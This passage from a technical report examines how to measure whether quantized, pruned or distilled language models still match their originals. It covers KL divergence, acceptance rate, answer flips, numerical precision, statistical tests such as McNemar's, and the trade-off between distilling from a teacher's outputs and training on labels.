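The divergence rises more than 300-fold, while the ratio falls by only a third. The ratios for Llama 2 7B are nearly the same, falling from 0.60 to 0.44. We would expect a square-root relationship if small changes to the logits grow with √KL and the top token changes wherever the runner-up was close enough to overtake it. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only roughly halves the number of changed tokens.

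This is weak evidence for a general law, though. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* cautions that almost any smooth rising curve will fit a dozen such points well, so it relies on models, configurations and texts that it kept out of the fit.

### Keeping only the top tokens

Saving ten probabilities per position takes far less space than saving more than a hundred thousand. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, include only the original model's ten most probable tokens in their scores. They argue that the other tokens have negligible probability because a language model's distribution is usually sharply peaked.

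That is reasonable for mild quantization, but the details matter for larger changes. Suppose the original model gives its top ten tokens a total of 90 percent, and the modified model raises them all proportionally, to a total of 95 percent. The sum over the ten tokens is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95), or −0.049, which is wrong because a divergence can't be negative. If the program rescales both lists to add up to one, the result is exactly zero, which is also wrong because the two models' predictions differ.

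Rescaling also hides the new token in the example above. If the modified model gives 30 percent to a token outside the original's top ten and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, the two rescaled lists are identical.

The simplest remedy is to add an eleventh entry that groups all the other tokens. In the example with 90 and 95 percent, this gives −0.049 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.021. The result is never more than the full divergence, because grouping tokens can only hide differences.

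### The expected acceptance rate

Helcig and colleagues propose a score that is easier to interpret than KL divergence. At each position, they add up the smaller of the two probabilities for every token:

expected acceptance rate = mean over positions of Σ min(p(v), q(v))

This is one minus the total variation distance. For the two distributions in the first example, in which "the" and "your" swapped probabilities, it is 0.44 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.82. The name comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model propose tokens and a large one accept or reject them. The sum is the probability that the large model accepts a proposed token.

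A rate of 0.99 means that the two models would pick the same token 99 percent of the time if their random draws were coordinated to make them agree as often as possible. If they draw independently, even two identical models often disagree. In that example, two copies of the original would pick the same token only 33 percent of the time.

An error of 1 percent per token also compounds. If the two models agree at a rate of 0.99 at each of 100 positions, the chance that they write the same 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, even with the best coordination.

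Pinsker's inequality guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 1 − √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence, but this bound is loose. Helcig and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.017 for Llama 3.1 8B quantized to 4 bits with QTIP. The bound for that model is 0.907, and the measured acceptance rate was 0.952. The two scores can also rank models differently. Llama 3.3 70B, quantized with the same method, had a higher KL divergence (0.024) but a slightly better acceptance rate (0.954).

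The acceptance rate is less sensitive to rare tokens than KL divergence, since a token with a probability of 0.001 can reduce it by at most 0.001. This makes it steadier but a poor choice for someone worried about rare facts. Helcig and colleagues use it mainly to set a threshold for when a quantized model counts as lossless.

### The first divergent token

The scores so far are calculated one position at a time. In real use, a changed token becomes part of the text and may change everything after it. Deiseroth and colleagues measure how many tokens two models generate before they first differ, when both decode greedily. The original model generates a continuation, and the tester finds the first token where the modified model would have chosen differently. This needs only one pass of the modified model over the original's text, because the two models would have generated the same text up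 to that point.

Two related scores compare the modified model with the original on the same text. The share of divergent tokens counts every position where the modified model's top choice differs from the original's, with the original's token replacing it each time before the model continues. Divergent perplexity is the modified model's perplexity on the original's continuation.

They also prove that ordinary perplexity can miss such differences completely. If the original's top two tokens are nearly tied at every position, raising the runner-up just enough to win hardly changes the perplexity but changes the greedy choice everywhere. Divergent perplexity is safer because a low value limits how many tokens can have changed. A token with a probability above one half is always the top choice, so every changed token has a probability of at most one half and adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats to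 the total loss. A divergent perplexity of 1.05 therefore means that at most 7 percent of the tokens changed. A high value doesn't prove that anything changed, because an exact copy of a model whose top tokens have low probabilities also has a high divergent perplexity.

In their experiments, Deiseroth and colleagues converted 150 components of Llama 2 7B, about 80 percent of its parameters, to 8 bits with simple rounding. They chose the components by different scores and compared the results:

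| How they chose the components | Perplexity | Mean first divergent token | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.500 | 46 | 50.72 |
| Divergent perplexity | 5.490 | 54 | 50.75 |
| First divergent token | 5.489 | 72 | 50.75 |

The last two models have almost the same perplexity and benchmark scores, yet one matches the original's output for a third longer before diverging. This comparison somewhat favours the first divergent token, which was used both to choose the components and to judge the outcome. The pruning results are more independent because they were judged by perplexity. Removing 75 percent of the weights of Llama 2 13B, with retraining between rounds, gave a perplexity of 8.1 when the first divergent token was used to decide how much to prune from each component, and 13.5 when every component was pruned equally.

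The first difference between two models' outputs may be unimportant. Helcig and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model's greedy answers to 15 prompts through a quantized copy with an acceptance rate of about 0.99. The top token differed at 1.9 percent of the 6,531 positions. If those differences are evenly spread, the first comes after about 50 tokens on average. Yet Helcig and colleagues found only small changes of style, such as synonyms and punctuation, and no factual errors. The score gives a synonym and a wrong dosage the same weight, so somebody still has to read a sample of the differences.

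### When rounding errors exceed the divergence

KL divergence can't be negative, but programs sometimes report negative values. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the negative values were the visible part of a larger error.

An example with two tokens shows the cause. Suppose the original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the modified model gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the KL sum are −0.000999 and +0.001001, which nearly cancel, leaving 0.000002. The program computes these terms from the logarithms of the probabilities, which are close to −0.69. A standard 16-bit number (FP16) can only represent values of that size in steps of about 0.0005, so the rounding error can be a hundred times larger than the answer and make it too high or too low.

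The usual advice has been to replace negative results with zero. That removes the impossible values but leaves the equally wrong positive ones, so it can also push the average up. A better method starts from a different form of the same sum:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ [ p ln(p/q) − p + q ]

The extra terms add up to zero over the whole vocabulary because both distributions add up to one. Every bracket is now zero or positive, so the sum no longer depends on large terms cancelling. In the example, the two brackets are each about 0.000001. Yang and colleagues also compute ln(p/q) from the differences between the two models' logits, before the probabilities are rounded.

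They tested this on quantized versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For an 8-bit version with a true divergence of 0.00045, PyTorch's standard function in FP16 gave a result 19 percent too low, with negative values at 30 percent of the tokens. One of its averaging options returned exactly zero, because it also divides by the vocabulary size and the result is too small for FP16. A repaired function still gave a result 16.5 percent too high when its input was rounded probabilities. Computing from the logits gave the right value. For 3-bit and 4-bit versions, with divergences between 0.1 and 1 nat, the standard function was accurate to about 0.1 percent.

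The errors matter more when someone compares very small divergences. Yang and colleagues quantized one layer at a time to find the most sensitive ones, and the FP16 function gave a negative average divergence for 24 of the 28 layers. They also trained small networks to match exact copies of themselves, which should have changed nothing. Training with PyTorch's functions made the networks differ from their copies in all 2,160 runs, while training with the logit method left them unchanged in all 720. They found no measurable effect of this kind when they distilled a real language model.

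For most testers, it is enough to use a simpler remedy and convert the logits to 32-bit numbers (FP32) before calculating the divergence. When Yang and colleagues did this with the same logits, the standard function gave accurate averages for both 8-bit models and ranked all the layers correctly. Converting the logits to BF16, a 16-bit format with coarser steps than FP16, changed the divergence by between 31 and 124 percent, and no later calculation can undo that change.

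Saving the logits can also introduce error, because llama.cpp stores them as 16-bit integers. Comparing the 16-bit Llama 3 8B with its own saved logits gave a divergence of 0.00055. The divergence for q8_0 is 0.00136, so a good part of it may come from saving the logits rather than from quantization.

### The original against itself

Even calculating the divergence exactly doesn't bring the noise floor to zero, because the same weights can produce slightly different logits from run to run. Computers round after each operation, so the result depends on the order of operations, which varies with the code and the number of texts processed at once. Yang and colleagues ran their Qwen model in several ways and measured the divergence between the runs. The reference run processed eight texts together, each in a single pass.

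| Number format | What changed in the other run | KL divergence | Top token differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | One token at a time | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% |
| FP16 | One token at a time | 0.00002 | 0.3% |
| BF16 | One token at a time | 0.0011 | 1.9% |
| BF16 | One text at a time | 0.0011 | 2.0% |
| BF16 | Different code for the attention layers | 0.039 | 8.0% |

Two BF16 runs of the same model differ by about 0.001 nats, more than twice the divergence of the best 8-bit version in FP16. Using a different implementation of attention raises the difference to 0.039 nats. These figures come from one small model and 2,048 positions of text, so the noise floor can be this high, but it may differ for other models.

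A tester should therefore measure the original against itself first. The second run should differ from the first in the ways the modified model's run will differ, such as the batch size, hardware or inference software, because an identical run may reproduce the same rounding errors and give zero divergence. Quantized models often need their own code, which can add to the divergence. Yang and colleagues avoided this by converting the published quantized weights back to FP16 and running them through the same code as the original. A tester who wants to know what users will experience should use the deployment code, but then the divergence reflects the whole system and not just the change to the weights.

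## Pruning and quantization: when accuracy holds but answers change

People who prune or quantize a model usually want a drop-in replacement for the original, so they have good reason to compare the two directly. But developers of compression methods mostly report accuracy on standard benchmarks and treat a small drop as evidence that little has changed.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Dutta and colleagues checked this assumption in 2024 on chat models of the time: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Yi with 6 and 34 billion. They applied six quantization schemes, which store the weights in 8 or 4 bits and in some cases also round the activations, and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within one point of the original's, but far more answers changed. These are some of their MMLU results:

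| Model | Quantization | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| Yi 6B | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% |

The paper summarizes the results as accuracy changes of 0 to 2 percent and flips of up to 13.6 percent, but the model with 13.6 percent flips lost 2.36 points of accuracy, so it isn't an example of stable accuracy. The 8-bit Yi model is a better example.

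The clearest case comes from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems that the model answers with a written solution. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored exactly the same as the original, 69.5 percent, yet 12.4 percent of the answers flipped. That works out to 82 answers going from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Flips were rarer on easier tests, at 2 to 4 percent on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

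Pruning also caused flips. On MMLU, they rose almost linearly as Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B one by one, while accuracy barely changed. Flips also rose steadily as they removed more weights with Wanda, a pruning method that accounts for how active each weight's input usually is.

Across models and quantization schemes, the flip rate on MMLU and the KL divergence rank the modified models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.981 (1 would be the identical order). Some of this agreement is expected, because the schemes range from almost harmless to severe and any reasonable distance score would separate the extremes. Still, a tester who already has benchmark results for both models can count flips as a substitute for KL divergence, with little extra computation.

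### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

A near balance between right answers lost and wrong answers corrected seems unlikely at first. Only one of a question's four options is right, so a random change should turn a right answer wrong more easily than it corrects a wrong one. Most of these models also started with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities a model gives its top two options. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the margin is small, so wrong answers changed about twice as often as right ones, or more.

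That model answered 63.2 percent of the questions correctly before quantization. Its 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones, which is 3.2 and 4.9 percent of all questions. If the changed wrong answers had moved to the other three options at random, a third of them would have become right, and accuracy would have fallen by about 1.6 points. About half became right instead, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, evidently because the model's second choice is right more often than a random option.

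Suppose a calibrated model gives option B a probability of 41 percent and option C 39 percent. Because the model is calibrated, these are also how often each option is right, so switching from B to C lowers the expected score on that question by only 0.02. In general, the expected drop equals the gap between the two options' probabilities. Mild compression mostly changes answers where that gap is small, so many answers can change while accuracy falls only slightly.

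More severe compression also overturns decisions with wide margins, and the changes in each direction no longer cancel out. Command R+'s accuracy on GSM8K fell to 50.3 percent at 4 bits. About 6 percent of the answers still went from wrong to right, the same share as at 8 bits, but the share that went from right to wrong rose from 6 to 25 percent.

### Perplexity and symmetric noise

Dutta and colleagues make a similar argument about perplexity. If quantization adds symmetric noise to the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, the increases and decreases cancel and the perplexity stays the same. To demonstrate this, they added random noise of increasing size to the outputs of Llama 2 13B. The perplexity they report stayed at 5.70 throughout, while the divergence rose:

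| Standard deviation of the noise | Reported perplexity | KL divergence | Correct token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 43% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 22% |

The argument leaves out a step, however. Once there is noise on every token, the probabilities no longer add up to one, and a program has to rescale them before it can sample from them. If ε(v) is the noise on token v and y is the correct token, then after rescaling

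change in the log-probability of y = ε(y) − ln Σ p(v) exp(ε(v))

The first term averages to zero, but the second doesn't, because the exponential function magnifies upward noise more than it shrinks downward noise. Averaged over the noise, the logarithm of the sum is exactly the KL divergence. The label loss should therefore rise by as much as the divergence, which would raise the perplexity to about 7.0 in the second row and 37 in the third. We would expect a constant 5.70 if the calculation used the noisy log-probabilities without rescaling them.

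In the llama.cpp measurements, label loss and divergence rose almost in step, which supports this correction. Random damage does raise perplexity, but the increase is easy to dismiss. A 0.01-nat rise in label loss increases perplexity by 1 percent, while at a divergence of 0.01 nats in Llama 3 8B, about 5 percent of the top tokens change.

### Do users get worse answers?

A flip on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that anyone would be less happy with the model. Dutta and colleagues therefore also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with free-form answers, and had GPT-4 score the answers out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its quantized versions scored 6.80 to 7.23. Yi 34B scored 7.39, and its quantized versions scored 7.05 to 7.34. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower.

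These differences aren't much larger than the noise. Two quantized versions of Llama 2 13B scored about 0.3 points higher than their original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to variation in GPT-4's judgments. The same variation could explain part of the losses. The 8-bit GPTQ version of the 70B model, which flipped only 0.3 percent of its MMLU answers, scored 0.2 points lower than the original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yagubyan repeated each comparison between two answers fifty times and found that the preferred answer changed in 13.6 percent of trials on average.

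Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's answers and found about 30 questions where the quantized versions had problems. One question asks what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. The original model correctly answered that the radius and the period both increase, while the 8-bit and 4-bit versions said that the radius shrinks and justified this with incorrect physics. On another question, the 4-bit version ignored the instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. They describe this reading as subjective, and a blind comparison of all 80 questions would have been stronger evidence. They treat flips as a warning that a model behaves differently, which may or may not make its answers visibly worse in a particular use.

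### The original also flips against itself

Answers can flip even without compression. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command on six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions, and 1.3 percent of the answers flipped. Switching to a single GPU, older hardware or different inference software raised the rate to between 2.4 and 2.8 percent.

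Nearly all the flips between the two identical runs came from MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, where 6.6 percent of the answers flipped. Four of the other five benchmarks had none. In a long written solution, a rounding difference has many chances to change a token, which can then change everything after it. The noise floor for flips, like that for KL divergence, therefore has to be measured on the task in question. Some of the flips in Command R+'s written GSM8K solutions may well have had nothing to do with quantization. This objection applies less to Dutta and colleagues' MMLU results, because the model only had to produce a single letter.

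Kübler and colleagues at Amazon also object to calling a drop of up to 2 percent negligible. Whether a drop of that size could be chance depends on the number of questions and how many answers flipped, so a fixed limit can't settle it.

### A test for real losses

Kübler and colleagues adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The tester sets aside every question that both models got right or both got wrong. If the two models are equally good, each remaining flip is like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to be a gain as a loss. With b newly wrong answers and c newly right ones,

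p-value = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so many losses. The test is one-sided because it checks only for a decline. In the invented example of 100 questions and 20 flips, 15 losses and 5 gains give a p-value of 0.02, while 10 losses and 10 gains give 0.59.

Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model with its attention calculations and KV cache in 8 bits. The KV cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already read.

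| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Original model wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

Accuracy fell from 42.43 to 41.65 percent, a drop of 0.79 points before rounding. If losses and gains were equally likely, about 1,142 of the 2,283 flips would be losses, with a standard deviation of 24. The actual number, 1,241, is more than four standard deviations higher, and the exact p-value is 0.000017.

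Much of this precision comes from comparing the models question by question. When the models are equally good, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

standard error = √(flip rate / number of questions)

This gives a standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would give 0.44, and the drop would then be less than two standard errors.

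Another 8-bit version of the model had almost as many flips, 8.7 percent compared with 9.0, but 1,095 were losses and 1,106 were gains. The p-value was 0.60, so there was no sign that this version was worse. A rule that rejected every model with more than 5 percent flips would have rejected both. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the direction of the flips instead of their number.

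That is good advice for checking whether a model got worse, but it doesn't help someone who needs the same answers as before, because 8.7 percent is still about three times as many flips as a change of hardware or software caused.

By the standard-error formula, some of the drops in Dutta and colleagues' results were probably real. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. For the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 70B, with 5.65 percent flips, the standard error is 0.20 points, and the drop of 0.78 points is almost four times as large. For the 4-bit GPTQ version of the 13B model, the drop of 0.14 points is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance.

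### How small a loss can the test detect?

Kübler and colleagues say their method can detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3 percent. Their evidence is a test of Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit KV cache, in which 453 of 20,282 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 changed from wrong to right. Pooling all the benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.025.

They also combined the benchmarks in two other ways. Comparing the largest drop on any single benchmark with the largest drop in simulated coin tosses gave a p-value of 0.046. Fisher's method, which combines the benchmarks' separate p-values, gave 0.076. Their rule counts a loss as significant if any of the three p-values falls below 0.05, which could in principle raise the false alarm rate to 15 percent, although it was lower in their simulations. These results are fairly weak evidence for a loss, particularly since they tested more than a dozen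 compressed models. With this many questions and flips, the pooled test would detect a true drop of 0.3 points about two times out of three.

Slightly larger drops are much easier to establish. An 8-bit version of the same 70B model lost 0.61 points with the same flip rate, and the pooled p-value was 0.000013.

More questions help only if their answers can flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times, with a little random sampling, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them, the model was right every time or wrong every time. Leaving those out would have nearly halved the number of questions and kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips in two quantized versions. But the trimmed test can't give an ordinary accuracy score, and it would miss a model that started failing questions the original had always got right.

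### Failing to find a loss

A p-value of 0.60 doesn't prove that two models are equally good. With only ten questions, even a serious decline might go unnoticed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends that testers first state how large a difference they would accept and then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. For a limit of m, with 5 percent allowed for error in each direction and an 80 percent chance of success if the models really are equally accurate,

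number of questions ≈ 6.18 × flip rate / m²

At MMLU's typical flip rate of 14 percent, showing that two models are within 2 points of each other takes 2,164 questions, and showing that they are within 1 point takes four times as many. The difficulty of the questions affects these numbers only through the flip rate. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, has a typical flip rate of 4.8 percent, so it needs only 749 questions for the 2-point limit.

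The 8-bit model with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains would easily pass such a test. The standard error of its change in accuracy is 0.19 points, so the true change is probably between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 0.4 points.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public question-by-question results, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two models had the same score, but some answers flipped in 128 of those. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

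The records also show that compression has improved. The median flip rate was 13.7 percent for volunteer-uploaded quantized versions of 2023-era models and 4.8 percent for a company's later quantized versions of Llama 3.1. Dutta and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much a carefully quantized recent model changes. Yet in about 70 percent of the older comparisons and 78 percent of the newer ones, the evidence was not enough to show either that the scores differed or that they were within 2 points of each other.

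Choosing between two compression methods is harder still. Singh quantized Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using the same sample texts to guide both. The two versions' average GSM8K scores differed by 0.58 points, but 17.7 percent of their answers differed in correctness. In five of eight such comparisons, changing the sample texts changed which method scored higher.

### Task-lossless and distribution-lossless compression

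Helcig and colleagues define two standards for a compressed model. The model is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within normal sampling variation, and they require it to keep at least 99 percent of the original's accuracy on average. It is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the original's, and they require an expected acceptance rate of about 0.99.

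The method measures how sensitive each group of layers is to being stored in 2 to 8 bits, then searches for the smallest average number of bits that meets the chosen standard.

| Model | Bits per parameter, task-lossless | Bits per parameter, distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |

Keeping the original model's predictions therefore takes 1 to 3 more bits per parameter than keeping its benchmark scores. Someone who only needs a model that does well on similar tasks can save that memory.

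The extra bits can still matter when the scores are equal. Qwen3 8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on GSM8K the task-lossless version used 2.2 percent more reasoning tokens than the original. A version with 4 bits throughout used 2.9 percent more. Both scored slightly higher than the original, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the extra computation. The distribution-lossless version showed no increase in reasoning tokens.

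The choice of rounding grid also matters more when a quantized model is judged against the original model than when it is judged against the data. A symmetric quantization grid is centred on zero, while an asymmetric one covers only the range of the weights. If the weights in a layer run from −0.8 to 1.2, a symmetric grid must run from −1.2 to 1.2. With the same number of levels, its steps are 1.2 times as wide as the asymmetric grid's, and the variance of the rounding error is 1.2² = 1.44 times as large. For Llama 3.1 8B, Helcig and colleagues needed 7.0 bits to reach an acceptance rate of 0.99 with symmetric grids and only 5.5 with asymmetric ones. The choice made little difference to average benchmark accuracy.

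When the model had to answer MMLU-Pro questions with a single token and no reasoning, a 4-bit version with asymmetric grids kept 88 percent of the original model's accuracy, and one with symmetric grids kept 83 percent. When a model can reason first, a changed token often doesn't affect the final answer.

### What an unchanged benchmark score can establish

Helcig and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of six models and measured how accuracy fell as the KL divergence from the original model grew. Every model kept its original accuracy while the divergence was below 0.01 nats. Beyond that, accuracy fell more in mathematics and programming than in other tasks, and it fell least in finding a passage in a long text. Larger models tolerated more divergence.

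This makes 0.01 a useful rule of thumb, but probably not a point where damage suddenly begins. In the same paper, accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the divergence when the changes are small. A loss below 0.01 may be too small for a benchmark to detect, since even an uncompressed model's scores vary by about 1 percent from run to run when it samples its answers.

The relationship between divergence and accuracy loss also differs a lot between models. Of the two Llama models quantized to 4 bits with QTIP, the 8B model lost 2.1 percent of its accuracy, while the 70B model lost only 0.1 percent even though its divergence was higher. A version of the 70B model quantized with YAQA, another method, was closer to the original in both divergence and acceptance rate but kept slightly less of its accuracy, 99.5 percent instead of 99.9. Differences that small can't show which version is better.

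An unchanged score therefore puts an upper limit on how much accuracy a model could have lost on that kind of question, but it is weak evidence about how much else changed. A test with more questions gives a tighter limit on the lost accuracy.

Even a flip count misses changes that leave the chosen answer the same. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit model on yes-or-no questions about pictures. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. The scores behind the answers could still move towards those the model produced when average image data replaced the picture, which suggests that the model was relying less on the picture.

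Scoring rules can affect measured accuracy more than compression does. Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's GSM8K solutions, and measured accuracy rose from 23 to 57 percent even though the solutions were the same. Comparing an original model with a compressed one means little unless both are scored in exactly the same way.

### When removing weights raises accuracy

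Compression can also change a model's behavior for the better. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) used singular value decomposition to split selected weight matrices into components ordered by size, then removed the smallest components without further training. They used a fifth of each dataset to choose the matrix and how much to remove, and tested on the rest.

Changing one matrix raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 13.1 to 24.0 percent on CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge. At least 10.9 percent of its answers therefore flipped, more than in most of Dutta and colleagues' quantized models. Nearly all of these flips were probably gains, because Sharma and colleagues found that the set of correctly answered questions only grew as they removed more components. The model would still look badly damaged if it were judged only by its distance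 from the original.

Most of the newly correct answers were about facts that are rare in the training data. Before the change, the model often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model gave similar common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the small components hold competing answers that keep the model from giving a weakly learned fact, but they don't explain why this happens mainly in the later layers.

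On GPT-J's training text, however, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 for this type of matrix, an increase of about 0.04 nats in label loss, while the label loss on CounterFact fell from 5.78 to 5.05. So even the comparison with labels can favor either the original or the changed model, depending on the text. On a test of guessing a person's gender from a short biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent, but its label loss got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. Its top answer was right more often, but the average log probability it gave the correct answers fell.

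*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports a later result for two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B. Both diverged from the original by 0.10 nats on GSM8K, with nearly the same share of changed top tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. The gain is a single result and may be partly luck, but chance can't plausibly explain the 38-point gap between the two methods.

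### Harm that an average hides

Average accuracy can also stay stable while a model gets much worse on a small group of examples. Dutta and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found compressed image classifiers were more biased even though their accuracy had held up. These include *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by Sara Hooker and others.

Such losses are easy to miss because they can barely change overall accuracy. Suppose one class makes up 1 percent of the test images and its accuracy falls from 80 to 40 percent. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, and a gain of about 0.4 points on the other images would cancel it. The total number of flips doesn't show which groups they are in either. The tester has to compare the two models within each group, with enough examples from rare groups to make the comparison reliable.

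Kübler and colleagues found this kind of unevenness between benchmarks. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, accuracy over all 25,282 questions fell by 0.1 points, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, 17 answers became wrong and 4 became right. Their test for the largest drop on any single benchmark, which corrects for choosing among six, gave a p-value of 0.014.

The differences were much larger in a pruned version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, in which two of every four weights are zero and which had further training to recover some of the loss:

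| Benchmark | Questions | Original | Pruned | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 12,032 | 32.9% | 29.4% | −3.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 46.4% | 46.5% | +0.1 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 5,000 | 19.0% | 12.7% | −6.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 29.6% | 28.5% | −1.1 |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 756 | 38.5% | 46.6% | +8.1 |
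| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 8.0% | 13.3% | +5.4 |

The simple average of the six benchmark scores rises by 0.4 points because the two smallest benchmarks have the largest gains. When every question is weighted equally, accuracy falls by 2.6 points, and the model's mathematics score has fallen by a third.

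## Distillation: matching the teacher or getting the answer right

When quantization costs a model too much accuracy, developers can train the quantized model further to recover some of it. They then have to choose whether it should learn from example answers or from the original model's outputs. In January 2026, NVIDIA published a direct comparison. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, converted Llama Nemotron Super V1, a 49-billion-parameter model, to a 4-bit format called NVFP4. They trained one copy to predict the text of example answers and another to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities. Both used about 0.3 billion tokens from the original's own fine-tuning data. These are the results on 5,000 held-out examples from the same data:

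| Model | Label loss | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.408 | 0 |
| 4-bit, trained on labels | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| 4-bit, trained on the original's outputs | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The label-trained model is a perfect replacement when judged by label loss, and the output-trained model is slightly worse. But the label-trained model's divergence is about ten times that of the q4_K_M version of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. The output-trained model's divergence is below 0.01 nats, the level at which Helcig and colleagues began to see accuracy fall.

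The correction term (the change in label loss minus the divergence) is −0.311 for the label-trained model. So the training did more than undo the rounding damage. It taught the model patterns in these example answers that the original hadn't learned, and this exactly offset the divergence from the original. For the output-trained model the term is only +0.004.

### The distillation loss

The usual loss for distillation combines the two targets:

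loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss

distillation loss = −τ² Σ p_τ(v) ln q_τ(v)

Here p_τ and q_τ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after dividing their logits by a temperature τ. At τ = 1, the distillation loss is KL(p ‖ q) plus the teacher's entropy. The student can't change that entropy, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the divergence from the teacher. Xin and colleagues used τ = 1 and no label loss (α = 0) for the output-trained model.

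A higher temperature gives improbable tokens more weight in the student's training. In this report's first example, the four tokens had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A temperature of 4 changes these to 0.30, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.20. The higher temperature also makes the gradients smaller, and the factor τ² compensates for this.

At τ = 1, mixing the two losses is the same as training on a mixed target. Both terms contain −ln q(v), so their weights add up, and a sufficiently flexible student ends up at

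q(v) = α d(v) + (1 − α) p(v)

where d is the true distribution of the labels. With α = 0.5, the student therefore makes only half the correction that the labels support, as with the KL penalty described earlier. Whether this compromise is better than copying the teacher depends on how good the labels are.

### Why training on correct answers made a model worse

The models with equal label losses in the first table differed in ability. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original Llama Nemotron scored 46.0 percent and the quantized version without further training scored 32.3. Training the quantized version on labels raised its score to 41.5, and training it on the original's outputs instead raised it to 45.6.

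The gap was much larger for AceReason Nemotron 1.1 7B, a smaller model that specializes in mathematics and programming:

| AceReason version | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| Quantized only | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Quantized, trained on labels | 62.1 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| Quantized, trained on outputs | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |

Quantization cost this model 4.8 points on AIME25, and training on labels cost it another 12.6.

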